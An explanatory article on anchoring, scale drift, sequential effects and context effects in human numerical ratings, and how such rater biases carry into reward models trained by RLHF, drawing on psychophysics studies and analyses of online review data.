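# Anchoring and Drift in Human Numerical Ratings, and Their Effect on Rewards Learned from Them

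## What a rating measures and how it becomes a reward

People score the outputs of many learning systems, and developers use the scores to train the systems to produce outputs that score well. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple version, one person rates a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10 over four days, and the developers then train the chatbot to earn high ratings. The person gives one answer an 8 on Monday and another of about the same quality a 6 on Thursday. The training procedure receives the two numbers but no information about how the person arrived at them.

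### From impression to number

Before giving the answer an 8, the rater forms an impression of it, an inner evaluation that nobody else can observe. *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) describes judgement as a chain of functions. One function maps the physical item to a subjective value, and another, the judgement function, maps the subjective value to the overt response. Here, "response function" means that last step, the mapping from impression to reported number.

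A rater's scores for the same kind of answer can fall for two reasons. The rater may have come to think less of such answers, or may think the same of them but report that opinion with a lower number. To interpret any shift in ratings, we need to know whether the rater's impression changed or only the number used to report it.

*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) repeated an experiment that Birnbaum had reported in 1999, in which each participant judges how large a single number is. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the number 9 rated it 6.10 on average, while a separate group rated 221 only 4.51. Presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221. When participants used an unnumbered slider or a scale from 1 to 1000 instead, 221 was rated higher than 9. The likely reason for the original result is that many people misread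 the task. Of the 110 people who rated 9 on the original scale, 60 answered "9", apparently taking the response scale for the range of numbers under discussion. Leong and colleagues think this confusion is unlikely in ordinary rating tasks. But people also rated −2 as larger than 2 on the slider, where no such confusion is possible, probably because a negative number brings other negative numbers to mind for comparison.

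Chatbot answers have no agreed order of size to check the ratings against, so the experiment has to be designed to separate how raters see the answers from how they use the scale. Mellers and Birnbaum had students rate the darkness of dot patterns. Both groups saw the same six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, plus five more that were light for one group and dark for the other. The group with the light set rated 12 and 18 dots further apart than 60 and 90, and the group with the dark set did the opposite. Single ratings alone can't show whether the two groups saw the patterns differently or only used the scale differently, because a rating records only the final result of both.

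Eighty new judges then saw the patterns in pairs and estimated how much darker one was than the other. If the surrounding set had altered the impressions, the two groups should have ranked these differences in different orders. They ranked them in much the same order, and a model in which people subtract one impression from the other fitted both groups with nearly identical impressions, so the set had changed the response function rather than the impressions. This result may not hold for other kinds of judgement, because in a third experiment, where judges compared the darkness of dots with the size of circles, the estimated impressions of the dots did shift with the set.

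### A working model

A straight line describes a response function well enough for most of what follows:

rating = offset + slope × impression + noise

The offset sets how high the ratings are overall, and the slope sets how far apart they are for a given difference in impression. Suppose two raters have the same impressions of two answers, 4 and 6 on some inner scale. A rater with offset 1 and slope 1 reports 5 and 7, while a rater with offset 3 and slope ½ reports 5 and 6. They seem to disagree about the second answer, although their impressions of it are the same. Offset and slope may differ between raters, and for one rater they may change with time or with the other items in the set.

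The inner scale has no natural unit, so a rater's offset or slope is informative only relative to another rater's, or to the same rater's on another day. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) therefore express all their results on one reviewer's scale and decline to say which reviewer was right. Their model, fitted to ratings of an AI system that conducts job interviews, has an offset for each reviewer but no separate slopes.

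*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits both parameters for 1,394 people who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Because their impressions can't be observed, it uses a computed prediction of answer quality instead. Each fitted slope therefore reflects both how the person uses the scale and how well the prediction matches their taste. The root-mean-square error of the predicted scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody and 23.3 with partly individual lines. The differences between raters are therefore real, but most of the scatter has other causes.

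The straight line is also a simplification. Raters usually answer in whole numbers and cannot go above 10, and the response function can curve. In *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983), students rated the overall performance of imaginary classmates from two exam scores. If impressions of the two exams add up and the response function is straight, a better second exam should raise the rating by the same number of points whatever the first score was. In a mostly weak class, it raised the rating by fewer points as the first score rose, while in a mostly strong class it raised the rating by more. Changing only the offset and slope of a straight line could not produce this reversal, but one set of impressions fitted both classes if the response function curved in opposite directions for the two.

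### Four explanations for an 8 and a 6

The gap between the Monday 8 and the Thursday 6 could be random noise, because the same rater does not always give the same answer the same score, even under the same conditions. If two people had given the scores, a stable difference between raters could explain the gap. It could also be a context effect, if the other answers on Thursday were excellent and made this one look ordinary. Finally, the rater may have become stricter during the week. Scale drift is a lasting change like this in the response function, while the quality of the items and the rater's impressions of them stay the same.

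Averaging many ratings reduces noise, because noise has no preferred direction. It does not remove a rater's strictness, which appears as a persistent gap when two people score the same items. A context effect should disappear when the old set of items returns, whereas drift continues whichever set is shown. These tests need ratings arranged for the purpose, and a plain list of scores in order of collection is not enough.

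Zhang and Esposito had such an arrangement in part. Over five months, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in roughly fortnightly batches. One reviewer covered the whole period, and a second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average rose only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjusting for reviewer it rose 0.102 a month, an improvement that the stricter reviewer's arrival had hidden. Batch alone explained 1.4 percent of the variation between individual scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 percent.

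The newcomer's strictness also varied with what was being rated. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations on delays in the conversation, where the reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, and close to zero on whether the video froze. The overlap between reviewers could not show whether both had drifted towards leniency together, because the scores would have looked the same if the interviewing system had improved. Zhang and Esposito have to assume that there was no such shared drift.

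Another approach is to repeat items without telling the annotators. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and 80 of the items were repeated this way. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times. Three of this annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, which is close to the balance that noise would produce. The other annotator gave 67 the same label, but labelled 5.6 percent of the recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0 percent in the next, which was done on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. The jump looks more like drift than noise, but it could equally mean that the annotator had come to find the phrases more annoying, which would be a change in the impression rather than in the response function.

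### Order and distance

Even when a rater is perfectly consistent, it is unclear how much can be inferred from the scores beyond the order of the answers. Suppose a rater gives chatbot P's two answers 6 and 6, and chatbot Q's two answers 3 and 10. Q has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. A second rater ranks the four answers in the same order but rarely scores above 8, so they give Q's better answer an 8 and the other three the same scores as before. Q's average is now 5.5, and P is ahead.

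If the ratings are read as ordinal, only their order has meaning. The two raters then agree completely, and comparing their averages is meaningless. If the ratings are read as interval, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal gaps in impression, so averages make sense and the raters disagree about how good the best answer was. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced these terms in the 1940s. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), his principle is to use only statistics that do not depend on which legitimate numbering was chosen. An ordinal scale permits any renumbering that preserves order, while an interval scale permits only a change of offset and a positive change of slope. The working model holds both offset and slope fixed, so it amounts to an interval reading of one rater's scores. Pooling raters with different offsets can destroy even the order, since one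 person's 5 may reflect a better impression than another's 6.

Statisticians have never agreed on how strictly to follow Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that his typology leaves old criticisms unanswered and ignores later developments in data analysis. Liddell and Kruschke, however, warn in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that an analyst who treats ordinal scores as evenly spaced has no sure way to notice the errors this causes. They recommend ordered-probit models, in which a rating records which of several bins a continuous impression falls into, and the analyst estimates the bins' edges. The dispute matters for machine learning because training a program to earn high scores usually means raising its average score.

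### From ratings to a trained program

People cannot score every output that a program produces during training, so developers use human feedback to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how good an output or a behaviour is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual ways of fitting one.

In regression, annotators score each answer separately, here on a five-point scale. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions come as close as possible to the scores, measured by the squared error:

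(predicted score − human score)²

The alternative starts from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make this quantity small:

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

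Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the best regression model scored 93.0 and the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Because the test checks only order, a reward model could do well on it even if the distances between its scores were badly distorted. When two answers had received the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, so a coarse scale can hide many preferences.

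According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone training language models uses comparisons and treats ratings as secondary. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, is trained on comparisons. Ratings are still used for robots and simulated bodies, and some methods use only their order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this with labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In the method that *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, people sort short clips of behaviour into classes, and the program sets the reward boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as people put there. If a rater started putting fewer clips in the top class, the reward a clip needs to enter it would rise.

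Once the reward model is ready, the developers train the policy, the rule by which the learner chooses what to do. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the policy to raise the average score. In RLHF, a penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original language model. The human raters take no part in this stage, but errors in their ratings can now affect the policy's behaviour. If Thursday's answers happened to be longer than Monday's, a reward model fitted by regression may attribute Thursday's lower scores to length, and the chatbot will then learn to give short answers even though the rater never minded long ones. Whether such errors cancel over many ratings depends on whether they coincide with features of the outputs, such as length.

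A rater's impression of an answer may also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material may come to prefer different answers, and that colleagues under the same conditions may shift together. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data on it yet. If it is right, correcting offsets and slopes would not remove the shift, because the raters would be reporting their impressions faithfully. Asking for comparisons instead of scores would not remove it either, because the comparisons would reflect the same altered preferences.

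## Judging each item against the one before it

The item a rater has just judged can affect the rating of the next one. Psychologists have studied this effect mostly with tones and lines. They know the true order and spacing of these items, so they can measure how far off each judgement is and in which direction.

### Miller's limit

People who hear two tones of different loudness one after the other can easily tell which is louder. But if an experimenter numbers ten such tones from quietest to loudest, plays one and asks for its number, people make many mistakes. The psychologist George Miller drew attention to this puzzle in 1956. Psychologists call the numbering task absolute identification, and participants usually learn the correct number right after each answer. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews half a century of results from this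 task.

To compare tones with tastes or lines, researchers measure performance in bits. Perfect identification of two equally likely items transmits one bit, of four items two bits, and of eight items three. For any number of equally likely items:

information transmitted = log₂(number of items) − uncertainty about the item that remains once the response is known

A participant who identifies ten tones without error leaves no uncertainty and transmits log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while one who guesses at random transmits nothing. As experimenters add tones within a fixed range, the information transmitted rises and then levels off. For loudness, the limit is about 2.2 bits, equivalent to identifying four or five tones without error (2^2.2 ≈ 4.6).

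The limits below come from the experiments that Stewart and colleagues list. The right-hand column gives each one as the number of items a person could identify perfectly.

| What varies | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3.0–4.9 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9–2.2 | 3.7–4.6 |
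| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 8.6–11.3 |
| Tilt of a line | 2.8–4.5 | 7.0–22.6 |

The similarity of neighbouring tones explains only some of the mistakes. Spreading the tones out helps while people can hardly tell neighbours apart, but the benefit soon runs out. Brown, Neath and Chater compared a set of tones running from 420 to 563 hertz with one running from 363 to 652 hertz, and participants made almost the same pattern of mistakes with both. Stewart and colleagues had 120 students identify 6, 8 or 10 tones, spaced either 6 or 12 percent apart in frequency. With the narrow spacing, the students' answers conveyed 1.26 bits of information about which tone had played, whatever the number of tones. Doubling the spacing raised this only to between 1.39 and 1.52 bits. In a later experiment with tones 25 percent apart, the figure was 1.41.

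Most of the mistakes therefore probably arise after hearing, when people turn an impression into a number. People label two neighbouring tones almost perfectly when no others are in the set, but find the same two tones much harder to label in a larger set. According to *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* (2025), the limit appears in every sense researchers have studied, while people can distinguish perhaps hundreds of levels when they compare two items directly.

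A ten-point rating scale can convey up to 3.3 bits, more than most people in these experiments could use reliably. The figures do not apply directly to quality ratings of chatbot answers, because the answers differ in many ways at once and have no correct rating. But people rating them may well have the same difficulty keeping ten levels steady in mind.

### Towards the last item, away from earlier ones

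In a loudness experiment by Ward and Lockhead, people's mistakes leaned toward the tone they had just heard, so they gave a loud tone too low a number after a quiet one and a quiet tone too high a number after a loud one. This assimilation grows with the difference in loudness between the two tones. The participants also showed contrast with earlier tones. If the tone two to five trials earlier had been loud, their numbers were slightly too low. The contrast is weaker than the assimilation and fades as more tones come in between. Stewart and colleagues know of no experiment on absolute identification without strong sequential effects, except where participants make no mistakes.

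The previous item, the participant's response to it and the correct number usually agree closely, so it is hard to tell which of them attracts the next response. Ward and Lockhead separated them by showing lines so dimly and briefly that people often misjudged the lines. Responses then moved towards the previous line but not towards the previous response. When people had to guess without seeing a line, their guesses moved towards the number just announced as correct.

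Without feedback, the previous response matters more than the previous item, and assimilation replaces the contrast with earlier items. People who rate chatbot answers are closer to this situation, since nobody tells them the right score.

The direction can also reverse when people sort items into a few categories, such as small, medium and large, instead of giving each item its own number. They then tend to place an item further from the previous one than it belongs, an effect called contrast. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* (2015) describes a strategy that could cause this, in which people switch category when an item looks very different from the last one. Suppose ten objects are ordered by size, with objects 1 to 5 in category A and 6 to 10 in category B. A participant who has just learned that object 10 belongs to B and now sees object 3 will correctly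 answer A, without having to remember anything about the categories. But the strategy can fail near the boundary. If object 5 follows object 1, it may also look different enough that the participant switches and wrongly answers B.

Stewart and Brown found this kind of dependence when people sorted tones into high and low. People were highly accurate only when comparing a tone with the one before it was enough to determine its category. The task should have been easy if they could have remembered even one fixed boundary.

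Scoring answers from 1 to 10 resembles both identification, because the numbers are ordered, and categorisation, because many different answers share each number. We therefore can't predict from the laboratory results whether a rater's scores will move towards the previous item or away from it. Contrast may also come from the whole set of items, an effect studied in range-frequency theory.

### The relative judgment model

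In the relative judgment model of Stewart and colleagues, people identify tones without any lasting memory of how loud each numbered tone is. They remember only the previous tone and its correct number, which they have just been told. They judge how much the current tone differs from the previous one and add that difference to the previous tone's number.

If this were all, people would make no mistakes as long as they judged differences accurately. The model therefore has two sources of error. People confuse the current difference with earlier ones, and there is noise when they convert the result into a response:

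response = last correct number + d₀ + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + ρ × noise

Here d₀ is the current item minus the previous one, d₁ is the previous item minus the one before it, and so on, measured in steps of the scale. The weights α₁, α₂, … lie between 0 and 1 and are smaller for older differences. The factor ρ is the number of responses still possible once the person has noticed whether the current item is higher or lower than the previous one. This version assumes that people know how large a difference makes one step. The full model includes a parameter for that conversion, and its fitted value was close to the value for an exact conversion.

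Suppose a listener hears tone 8, then tone 3, and now tone 7, and has just learned that the previous tone was number 3. The current difference is +4, and the one before it was −5. If α₁ is 0.1 and we ignore older differences, the response before noise is

3 + 4 + 0.1 × (−5) = 6.5

The listener's estimate falls near the border between 6 and 7, so they will often answer 6. This error is towards the previous tone, 3, and away from the one before it, 8.

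The noise grows with the number of responses that remain. Tone 7 is clearly louder than tone 3, so the listener must choose among the seven numbers from 4 to 10. After tone 6, only the four numbers from 7 to 10 would remain. With the noise level typical of the fitted participants, the standard deviation is about 1.6 scale points after tone 3 and 0.9 after tone 6. The noise does not depend on the physical distance between tones, so spreading them out does not reduce it. The assumption that noise grows with the number of remaining responses also helps explain why people identify the quietest and loudest tones best, since fewer responses remain on average when the current tone is near an end of the range. Errors are also more limited at the ends because listeners cannot answer 0 or 11.

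We can see why assimilation and contrast appear together by collecting the terms that belong to each item:

response = current item + α₁ × last item − (α₁ − α₂) × item two back − (α₂ − α₃) × item three back − … + ρ × noise

The last item has a positive weight, so it attracts the response. All earlier items have negative weights, because each α is smaller than the one before it. In the fits to individual students, the median values of α₁ to α₄ were 0.107, 0.080, 0.051 and 0.026. The last item has a weight of about +0.11, and each of the four items before it has a weight of about −0.03. These weights reproduce the strong assimilation and weak, drawn-out contrast that experimenters observe. Of the 119 students, 100 showed both effects and the advantage for items at the ends.

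The model also predicts that if people receive a wrong number as feedback, their next response will be wrong by the same amount. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 19 students and ten tones. On one trial in twenty, they announced a number that was off by one. The next response shifted in the same direction by 0.57 of a step on average, less than the full step the model predicts. They suggest that people may also remember something of the tone from two trials earlier.

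The shift after false feedback appeared even when the false number matched a participant's own wrong answer, which left no apparent mistake to correct. This is evidence against another explanation of the shift, that people have a lasting memory of the tones and renumber them all when they believe they have made a mistake.

In another experiment, Stewart and Chater played sounds at eight levels of loudness, choosing at random whether each was a pure tone or a hiss. When the kind of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous item had less influence on the response, but accuracy fell. This suggests that people need the previous item for comparison, and that comparing a tone with a hiss is harder than comparing two sounds of the same kind. If the previous item merely disturbed a judgement that people could have made without it, weakening its influence should have improved accuracy.

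For tasks without feedback, Stewart and colleagues assume that people treat their own last response as if it had been correct. An error in one response then carries over into the next, so a rater who worked this way would follow one overly generous score with several more. In a simulation of 100,000 trials that alternated between stretches with and without feedback, the information that responses gave about the current item fell from 1.23 bits with feedback to 0.73 without it. The additional information they shared with the previous response rose from 0.05 to 0.82 bits.

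### Is nothing remembered for longer?

In 2007, Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected to the noise term. A person who hears tone 10 after tone 1 has nine responses to choose from, but a person who hears it after tone 5 has only five. The model therefore adds the most noise after the largest jumps, which should reduce accuracy. But they pointed out that in Lacouture's experiment with line lengths, accuracy was highest after the largest jumps.

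*Absolute Identification Is Relative* (Stewart, 2007) examined three more data sets, and in all of them responses were more accurate after the largest jumps than after medium-sized ones. It showed that the original model predicts this advantage if its parameters are estimated from individual trials instead of averages. The largest jumps always end at one end of the range, where a response can be wrong in only one direction. The predicted advantage was still smaller than the observed one.

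Stewart then changed the model so that people sometimes compare an item with the one two back, if that one is much closer in size. In the sequence 9, 1, 10, for example, they would compare the 10 with the 9. The new version fitted better, but for line lengths and distances between dots it still underestimated people's accuracy after large jumps. He acknowledges that if people could compare an item with any earlier one, the model would effectively become one with long-term memory. On this view, the two sides disagree mainly about how long people can usefully remember an item's size.

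Petrov and Anderson's ANCHOR model (2005) does include such a memory, in which people store examples of items with their numbers. When a new item appears, they recall one example and give its number, adjusting it if the new item seems larger or smaller. They more easily recall examples that are similar to the new item or were used recently, and recalling recent ones draws responses towards the last number given.

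Stewart and colleagues, who have a competing model, simulated ANCHOR with Petrov and Anderson's published settings. The simulated responses showed assimilation on average, but unlike in people, it did not grow with the distance between successive items. Items from further back also attracted responses when they should have repelled them. Recalling the last number more often makes people more likely to repeat it, but does not make the pull increase with distance.

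Brown, Marley and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification*, combine short-term and long-term memory in a model called SAMBA. As Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) describe it in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, people judge each item against the remembered ends of the range, but on some trials they use the previous item in place of one of the ends. Activity left over from the last response causes assimilation, and attention that lingers on the last item causes contrast. SAMBA can also account for the effect of false feedback if people use feedback to maintain their memory of the ends. Guest and colleagues judge that SAMBA explains more of the known results than any other model, including response times, which the relative judgment model makes no predictions about.

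A purely relative account also has difficulty with unevenly spaced items. If tone 2 is much louder than tone 1, but tone 3 is only slightly louder than tone 2, no single difference corresponds to one step. *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (Stewart and Matthews, 2009) solves this with a look-up table that gives, for each previous number, the response that belongs to each size of difference. With this addition, the relative judgment model predicted the proportions of correct responses to three unevenly spaced tones with a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.059 for SAMBA.

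Stewart and Matthews argue that judgement is still relative in this version, because people can learn the table from differences and feedback without remembering how loud any tone was. Their opponents see the table as a long-term memory of the set. How well this version fits the data cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides accept that people learn something lasting about the spacing.

The models' predictions differ more clearly when the pause between items changes. If people confuse the current difference with earlier ones, a longer pause should reduce the confusion and weaken both assimilation and contrast. SAMBA predicts that a longer pause will weaken assimilation but strengthen contrast. In the experiments that Guest and colleagues review, contrast increased with longer pauses and assimilation stayed about the same. The contrast result supports SAMBA, but the assimilation result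 fits neither model in its original form.

Guest and colleagues also tested directly whether people can do what the relative judgment model requires. In their first experiment, students identified eight lines of different lengths. They also did a matching task, in which they had to find which of the eight lines, arranged in a circle, matched a line in the centre. Accuracy varied with line length in a similar way in the two tasks, as it should if identification involves comparing a line with remembered examples. In the second experiment, participants saw one line at a time and reported how many steps longer or shorter it was than the line before. They did this poorly, and their accuracy depended on the size of the jump quite differently than in identification. People who poorly judge the size of a jump are unlikely to rely on it to identify the next item.

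Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. He proposes that people do compare each item with the last, but notice only whether it is greater, smaller or about the same. They have just a rough idea of how large the difference is, and the larger it is, the more their estimate varies. Without feedback, his model is approximately:

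response = last response + B × (current item − last item) + noise

where B varies at random from trial to trial.

To test this, Laming had four people judge ten levels of loudness in 3,000 trials for each of three tasks, including identification without feedback. When the same tone came twice in a row, the two responses correlated at 0.52 to 0.74, depending on the person. Someone who placed the tone too high the first time usually did so again. After large jumps in loudness, the correlations were much lower and sometimes negative. If people added an accurately judged difference to their last response, the error in that response would carry over equally after small and large jumps.

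In this model, errors would accumulate until responses wandered off the scale. Laming prevents this by mixing in an expected response, calculated from a running average of earlier items. He argues that people need no stored sizes to compare items with, but a running average is a memory that reaches back beyond the last item. Older evidence also suggests that such memories can last. When Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of the whole set between days, people's responses were biased towards the previous day's numbering.

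A purely relative account is therefore hard to defend, and so is one in which people compare each item only with a fixed memory of the scale. In the remaining models, part of each response comes from the previous item or response. For someone who uses ratings as data, this shared feature matters more than the disagreement.

Laming's analysis also shows that the same data can yield either assimilation or contrast, depending on whether the calculation includes the previous response. When he looked only at the previous item, responses moved towards it (assimilation). When he also included the previous response, the previous item's own influence became negative (contrast). This follows from the formula above. A high previous item tends to come with a high previous response, which raises the next response, but for a given previous response, a higher previous item lowers the next response.

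### Do online reviews show it?

Online reviewers may wait days or weeks between ratings, and the restaurants they rate differ in many ways, whereas laboratory trials follow each other within seconds and use items that differ in a single respect. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, looked for sequential effects in 2.2 million Yelp ratings of businesses and more than 4 million Amazon ratings of films and television series, all from one to five stars. They regarded star ratings as closer to categorisation than to identification, so they expected contrast. They also hoped that knowing the effect could help correct ratings, as Mozer and colleagues had tried to do with judgements of the gap between two dots.

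Vinson and colleagues calculated each rating's deviation from the mean of the same reviewer's other ratings, which removes stable differences between generous and strict reviewers. They then fitted a line to predict this deviation from the reviewer's previous rating. On both sites, the predicted deviation fell by about 0.16 stars for each additional star in the previous rating, so it was about 0.6 stars higher after a one-star rating than after a five-star rating. The decline was smaller for ratings further back, and at seven ratings back it was only 0.01 to 0.03 stars per additional star.

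Vinson and colleagues interpret this as contrast that fades with distance. They say the previous rating explains about 2 percent of the variance on Yelp and 1.5 percent on Amazon, although their tables give 3 and 2.6 percent.

The method of calculation could produce such a result by itself, because the mean subtracted from each rating includes the previous rating. If a reviewer has only two ratings, the mean of the "other" ratings is just the first rating. If that first rating is one star higher, the second rating's deviation is one star lower, whatever the reviewer thought of the second restaurant.

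For a reviewer with *n* ratings, the previous rating makes up 1/(*n* − 1) of the mean. Even if all ratings were independent of each other, the line would therefore have a slope of

−1 / (*n* − 1)

The slope is −1 for two ratings, −0.25 for five and −0.02 for fifty. (Vinson and colleagues describe the mean both as the average of a reviewer's other ratings and as the average of the earlier ones. It contains the previous rating in either case.)

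The artefact's overall size depends on how many ratings each reviewer gave. The counts in the paper imply that the 1.7 million pairs of consecutive Yelp ratings came from roughly 200,000 to 300,000 reviewers. A reviewer with *n* ratings contributes *n* − 1 pairs, each with an expected slope of −1/(*n* − 1), so each reviewer's slopes add up to −1. Dividing the total across reviewers by the number of pairs gives an average slope of about −0.12 to −0.18. The same calculation for Amazon gives about −0.24. Stable differences between reviewers would bring these figures somewhat closer to zero, because they make the previous ratings vary more without affecting the deviations. The slopes Vinson and colleagues report, about −0.16, are therefore roughly what independent ratings would produce.

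The artefact also shrinks as the distance between ratings grows. Only people who have written at least eight reviews have a rating seven places back, and for them each rating is a small part of the mean. So the fading that looks like a weakening memory could come from the changing mix of reviewers.

Vinson and colleagues found that a one-star rating raised the next deviation more than a five-star rating lowered it, and that a four-star rating made little difference. They suggest this may come from a general tendency towards positive reviews. But any straight line fitted to centred deviations crosses zero at the average previous rating, which was 3.76 stars on Yelp and 4.19 on Amazon. Four stars is close to both averages, and one star is much further from them than five stars is, so we should expect this pattern from a straight line.

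As a check, Vinson and colleagues shuffled the ratings and found a slope of practically zero. Whether this rules out the artefact depends on how they shuffled. If they had shuffled each reviewer's ratings and then paired each rating with its new predecessor, the mean would still have contained that predecessor, and the artefact alone should have made the slope clearly negative.

Simply exchanging the previous ratings at random should give a slope of zero. A rating would then sometimes be paired with itself, and the positive relation in those pairs would cancel the negative relation in the others. The number of observations also suggests that the ratings were exchanged this way, since the shuffled Yelp data contain 1.9 million, compared with 1.7 million for consecutive ratings. Pairing the ratings with new predecessors should have left the number unchanged, because a reviewer's first rating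 in any order has no predecessor. The check therefore does not appear to rule out the artefact.

Leaving the previous rating out of the mean as well would solve this problem, since independent ratings would then give a slope of zero. But Vinson and colleagues point out another problem that would remain. After a terrible meal, people may choose their next restaurant more carefully and get a better meal. Their higher rating would then accurately reflect the better meal, with no change in how they judge. To rule this out, someone other than the reviewer would have to decide what comes next, as experimenters do when they play tones in random order.

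## How the rest of the set changes an item's rating

Putting items in random order prevents any item from regularly following a better or worse one, but the ratings are still not independent, because people also judge each item against the whole set. A context effect is a change in an item's rating caused by the other items in the set.

In 1968 Allen Parducci demonstrated such an effect with moral judgements. *The Spatial Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (Rowbotham, 1970) reports that students rated various acts on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning worse, following their "own personal set of values". Half of them read twelve mild misdeeds, such as cheating at solitaire or keeping a dime from a telephone booth. The other half read twelve grave ones, such as selling a hospital milk from diseased cattle. Six further acts appeared on both lists, and students judged them more leniently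 among the grave ones. For example, poisoning a neighbour's barking dog scored 4.19 on the mild list and 3.65 on the grave one.

The two groups may have held the same views about dogs and differed by half a point only because students with the grave list needed the top of the scale for murder.

### An average or a whole distribution?

Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, from the 1940s, explains the effect by proposing that people judge each item by how far it lies above or below a weighted average of everything relevant they have encountered, called the adaptation level. In a list of mild misdeeds the average severity is low, so poisoning a dog lies far above it and gets a harsh rating.

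Raters also compare an item with things that aren't on the page. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes a 1963 study that asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten answered 36 on average, college students 41, and people in their seventies 49. Adaptation-level theory fits these answers if each person's own age counts towards the average. The rater's surroundings may also affect ratings. Rowbotham sent 175 students to either a poor or a wealthy district of Vancouver, where they described the place in writing and then rated the six acts from both of Parducci's lists. The ratings differed between the two places, though the writing task may have given the surroundings more weight than they usually have.

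Parducci's own explanation, range-frequency theory, assumes that people take in how the items are distributed as well as where their average lies. Two tendencies then compete. Under the range principle, people divide the distance between the lowest and the highest item into equal steps, so a rating depends on where the item lies between those ends. Under the frequency principle, people use every part of the scale about equally often, so a rating depends on how many items rank below. The judgement J is a compromise between the range value R and the frequency value F:

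J = wR + (1 − w)F

R = (impression − lowest impression) / (highest impression − lowest impression)

F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

The lowest item has rank 1, so R, F and J all run from 0 to 1. The weight w is how much range matters relative to rank, and is often near 0.5. Rowbotham reports that in Parducci's tests the middle of the scale tended to fall halfway between the midpoint of the range and the median item.

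Suppose an item lies exactly in the middle of the range, so that R = 0.5. In a set of mostly low items it outranks three quarters of the others, and in a set of mostly high items only one quarter. With w = 0.5:

mostly low items: J = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

mostly high items: J = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating is 1 + 6J, which gives 4.75 and 3.25. The ratings differ by 1.5 points, although the impression of the item and the ends of the range are the same in both sets.

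Ratings within one set still put the items in the right order, because R and F both rise with the impression, but ratings from different sets may not. For example, a slightly better item, with R = 0.6, that outranks 35 percent of the items in the mostly high set has a J of 0.475 and a rating of 3.85. An analyst who pooled the two sets would therefore place it below the item that scored 4.75.

In the straight-line model of a response function, the range principle affects the offset and the slope. If one outstanding answer doubles the range, the range principle's contribution to the slope halves and the ratings of the other answers move closer together. The frequency principle bends the line. Ranks rise quickly where many items lie close together, so people spread their ratings of those items apart. Mellers and Birnbaum observed this with dot patterns, when people whose set was full of light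 patterns exaggerated the differences among light ones.

The dog-poisoning example can't distinguish Helson's theory from Parducci's, because the grave list raised the average, extended the range and lowered the poisoning's rank. A better test changes the ranks but keeps the average the same. Compare a set with impressions of 0, 1, 6, 8 and 10 with another of 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Both average 5, so if people judge items only against the average, the item at 6 should get the same rating in each. Range-frequency theory, with the same w = 0.5 and seven-point scale as before, predicts a rating of 4.3 in the first set, where the item ranks third from the bottom, and 5.05 in the second, where it ranks fourth.

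Birnbaum and Rouvere ran similar tests with salaries. They told people what others doing the same work earned and asked them how satisfied they would be with various amounts. When the others' salaries clustered in different places, the curves of satisfaction against salary crossed each other twice. A change in the average cannot produce such crossings, because it would raise or lower a whole curve.

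The double crossing is also evidence against the ensemble theory of Putnam-Farr and Morewedge (2021), in which people compare a salary with the mean and with the top or bottom of the range but ignore its rank. Putnam-Farr and Morewedge found no significant effect of rank in one of their studies. Birnbaum and Rouvere reply that the study was a weak test of rank, and they found the effect in their own experiments, which they designed as a strong test.

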